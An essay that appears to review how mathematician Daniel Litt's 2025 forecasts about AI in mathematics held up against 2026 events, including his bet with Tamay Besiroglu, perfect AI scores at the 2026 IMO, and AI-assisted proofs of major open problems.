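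The IMO itself still does not penalise wrong answers. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that officially took part in 2026. It submitted proofs for all six problems after they had passed its own checks. Four got full marks, for 28 points, and the other two got 2 points between them. The gold threshold was 29, so the system would have missed gold if it had recognised its two failures and left them out.

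Using a separate model as the judge doesn't fully solve the problem either. *QEDBench* (2026) compares AI judges with human graders on university-level proofs and finds that several of the judges are too generous. The worst, Llama 4 Maverick, gave scores up to 0.36 too high on average. On the same scale, human graders gave the best model's proofs an average of 0.91. Litt has tried AI tools that comment on draft papers and says their comments are often wrong or nitpicky, though he likes the nitpicky ones.

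Formal checking has advanced faster than Litt expected in 2025, at least outside the areas that are hardest to formalize. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, which left more than 200 for people to read. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for research mathematics. Even the Lean proofs needed some human work, because Lean can verify a proof of the wrong theorem and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

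## How Litt's reading has held up since

Litt's July 2025 thread contained no probabilities, but he had bet money on a closely related question four months earlier and he gave several numbers in the Epoch AI interview, so we can check a fair amount of his reading against events.

### The bet and the interview

On 9 March 2025 Litt posted a joke on X about inflated predictions for AI, and Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and co-founder of the company Mechanize, replied by proposing a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, an interview from August 2026, Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750 that by 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Under the terms Besiroglu (2025) gave in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*,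 the AI had to work autonomously, with no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt would be the judge.

Those odds are fair if the chance is 25%, so Litt presumably thought it was lower. He wrote at the time that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030 but was quite unlikely to produce one on its own, so the two men disagreed mainly about how autonomous AI would be.

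Epoch AI released its interview with Litt on 29 January 2026, according to the episode list for its podcast, *Epoch After Hours*. The recording is probably somewhat older, since Litt's latest count of dubious Hodge conjecture papers was for September and October. By then, his and Besiroglu's views had moved closer together. Litt said that 25% felt a bit low and that he would go "a little higher". He also thought it very likely that AI would have advantages over people in many areas of mathematics within 15 or 20 years. He said he based all this primarily on vibes.

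He was more pessimistic about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems each with a million-dollar prize, of which six were still open at the time. He expected AI to solve none of them autonomously in the next ten years, and people and AI together to solve at most one.

Litt gave a 15% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within ten years, based on the prospects of an existing approach rather than on AI progress. André Weil had proved an analogous statement about curves over finite fields, and many mathematicians have tried to extend his argument to the ordinary integers, where several of its steps stop making sense. When Greg Burnham asked whether AI progress had changed his estimate, Litt said it hadn't moved much, because the tasks AI could help with "don't seem to be the primary bottlenecks" for major conjectures. He left around a 5% chance that AI would be on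 track to do "something crazy".

Two of Litt's less dramatic forecasts have held up well. He thought it quite likely that within a year AI would autonomously resolve many "mildly interesting" conjectures, meaning ones that somebody had stated in print and preferably spent a few hours on. A little over eight months later, OpenAI released its 372 results. Be Giant's *Is this the end of math as we know it?* says they concern well-known questions that researchers had studied for years, a higher bar than Litt's. He had also decided not to spend time formalizing mathematics by hand because he expected the tools to improve dramatically within a few years, and they did so within one year.

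### The change of mind in February 2026

Only weeks after the interview came out, Litt wrote of the bet, "I now expect to lose", in an essay that Marginal Revolution quotes. The change was less abrupt than it looks, because the podcast was published after a delay and Litt says he had been moving his timelines slowly for a year. He thought his earlier comments had been cautious enough in content but not in mood. He had misjudged even the models that already existed. The First Proof results that month were also much better than he had expected.

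Litt still doubted that models were as original as the best mathematicians. He asked whether a model could invent a new technique or something like a scheme, the basic object of modern algebraic geometry. He then asked whether he or his readers could, and admitted that a model could fall far short of that standard and still be useful. He was also sceptical that research had any mystical part that models could never do.

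### Full marks at the 2026 IMO

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai in July. In *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Richard Chen (2026) of the South China Morning Post reported that RedNote's dots-note-3.0 had scored 42 out of 42, seven points more than the gold-level models of 2025. RedNote, a Chinese social media company, calls the model the lightest of the three in its family. Huawei also announced full marks for its system Celia.

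The conditions were stricter than in 2025. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that, by RedNote's account, the companies got the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit, without human intervention. The IMO's organisers then graded the solutions. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, also unofficially tested four other systems on the problems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) reports that, by his account, each scored 42.

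Only seven of the 666 students got full marks, so the exam wasn't easy. In 2025, five students got full marks and no AI system did. A perfect score mostly removes Burnham's doubt about whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof on very hard problems, at least those of the IMO's kind. It also leaves little more for the contest to measure, since 42 is the maximum score.

### Why Litt conceded

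On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results on open problems, which it credited to its new model Astra. Litt conceded the bet within about a week, more than three years early. He told Be Giant that no AI had yet produced an *Annals*-quality paper under the terms of the bet, but that he expected it to happen very soon. Conceding cost him $750, and he could have waited because he was the judge.

Litt thinks he made two mistakes. He had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, as if it did mathematics roughly as people do. In fact, the high-quality work that models do is "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. He had partly recognized this in the Epoch AI interview, where he called the bet a very poor proxy for AI being better than people at research. He said that some mathematicians publish in the *Annals* every year but still can't prove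 all the theorems he can.

He had also expected slower progress. In 2025 the models knew more than any person, and a person who knew that much would certainly have been doing very good mathematics, so he concluded that the models lacked some other abilities. They acquired some of these more easily than he expected, and turned out not to need others because their superhuman strengths could substitute.

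The second of these explanations reverses the implication of Litt's argument about benchmarks. If knowledge can replace reasoning on a benchmark, it can sometimes do so in research too, and a conjecture settled mainly by knowledge is just as settled as one settled by reasoning.

An OpenAI model's work on Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 is a good example. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most people who worked on it had tried to prove it, but the model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, which few specialists in this kind of geometry know well. Litt was one of the experts whose comments OpenAI published alongside the result. The model's breadth of knowledge mattered a great deal, though the case could also suggest that AI was finding results within reach that people had missed more or less by accident.

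### Litt's essays of August and September

Litt described the new results in more detail in *The End of Mathematics* (2026), the text of a talk he gave that August at a meeting at OpenAI. He called several of them striking and significant. He also noticed that different groups kept solving the same problems. Three groups proved Feige's 1/e conjecture almost simultaneously with very similar arguments, and two of the three said that AI had found the proof. Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, and an internal OpenAI model later found one too. Anthropic also reproduced many of OpenAI's results.

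This fits what Litt said in the interview, where he compared each model to a single mathematician with particular strengths and thought the existing models varied much less than people do. A list of AI results from several companies may therefore exaggerate how much of mathematics AI can do.

The organisers had asked the participants to assume that AI would become robustly superhuman at mathematics. In his talk, Litt imagined how progress might stall anyway if universities kept rewarding people for papers that nobody reads. He stressed that this was not a prediction. A month later, in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he adopted the assumption and wrote that such systems "will be here soon". His proposals for reforming the profession rely only on the weaker premise that people can now produce mathematical text without understanding it.

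He also wrote that AI had been unable to add two numbers reliably three years earlier, had reached gold at the IMO a year earlier, and was now "autonomously resolving major open questions". He found it hard to imagine another year of such progress but expected it. In July 2025 he had used the same gold scores to warn against reading too much into recent advances, but by September 2026 he was treating them as part of a trend.

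### How much people guided the results

Litt's forecasts mostly concerned autonomous work, so it matters what people contributed. He called some of the summer's results autonomous but said they had a "last mile" flavour, meaning that the AI finished a problem after deep recent work by others. In such cases, nobody has to give the model a hint because the literature already contains one. Human mathematicians also work this way, as Litt did in his 2024 solution.

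Anthropic had a fairly autonomous result about three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude couldn't, but it found something new about the Riemann zeta function, the function the hypothesis concerns, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Anthropic calls the result an unintended byproduct. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, later examined the work, and another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version. People chose the original problem and checked the result, but seem to have contributed little to the idea.

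A result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came out in September 2026. Litt had told Epoch AI that he could imagine somebody settling the Millennium problem about these equations within ten years, but he was thinking of news about a team using more traditional deep learning. A language model wrote the 2026 proof. Alpöge sent it to a specialist, who found it dreadful to read. They had verified it in Lean by 22 August and then worked around the clock to understand it and make it readable. People clearly did a lot of the explaining, but their share in the discovery is harder to judge.

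Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, and he had a larger part in finding it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". On a strict reading, Litt's forecast that AI would solve no Millennium problem autonomously still holds after this proof, but it would be generous to count that as a success. He had also said that AI couldn't help much with the real bottlenecks of such problems, which proved wrong within ten months. His limit of one solved problem in ten years, by anyone, was reached in the same period.

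The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean rather than a paper. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it unreadable to humans in its headline. In the interview, Litt had imagined something similar, a "weird", uncommented Lean proof of a hard theorem from which it would be very hard to extract a human argument. He had also guessed that a proof would need objects and theories that didn't exist yet. Lean can confirm that the hypothesis is true, but someone has to read the proof to learn whether it contains such a theory. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who ran his own checks, also confirmed a 76,000-line version, which should be easier to read.

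No public comment by Litt on the proof has turned up.

### The claims of July 2025

Sixteen months before an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, Litt wrote that such a proof was obviously not "clearly on the horizon". He was right about what people could see at the time. When Anthropic announced its zeta function result, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither humans nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, noted that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. But this defends only the word "clearly", and anyone who took Litt's answer to mean that the proof was far away would have been badly misled.

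His claim that gold at the IMO didn't by itself show research ability has held up better. He said in the interview that basically every frontier model had by then reached gold level on the 2025 problems. He asked such models for ideas whenever he thought about an open problem, and their ideas were "almost always nonsense". He could hardly remember one for a deep problem that seemed plausible at first glance. Later models did much better, but that doesn't make the 2025 gold scores evidence of research ability.

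The scores were a good sign of where things were heading, however, and some of the people who built the models predicted it better than Litt did. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI, for example, correctly predicted new theorems by the next year. Yudkowsky also argues that the Riemann hypothesis is hard to dismiss as a famous problem that happened to suit AI, because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

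Litt did worst on how long the remaining obstacles would take to overcome. He was careful on this point in his thread but less so in the later interview, where he said that overcoming them was "more or less required" for models to become very good at mathematics, and that he would expect high-quality research once models could do software projects that take a person six months. By August 2026 he no longer thought all the missing abilities were necessary. In September he still considered AI arguably worse than people at building theories and asking questions, two abilities he had told Epoch AI to watch for, but it was already settling major open problems without them.
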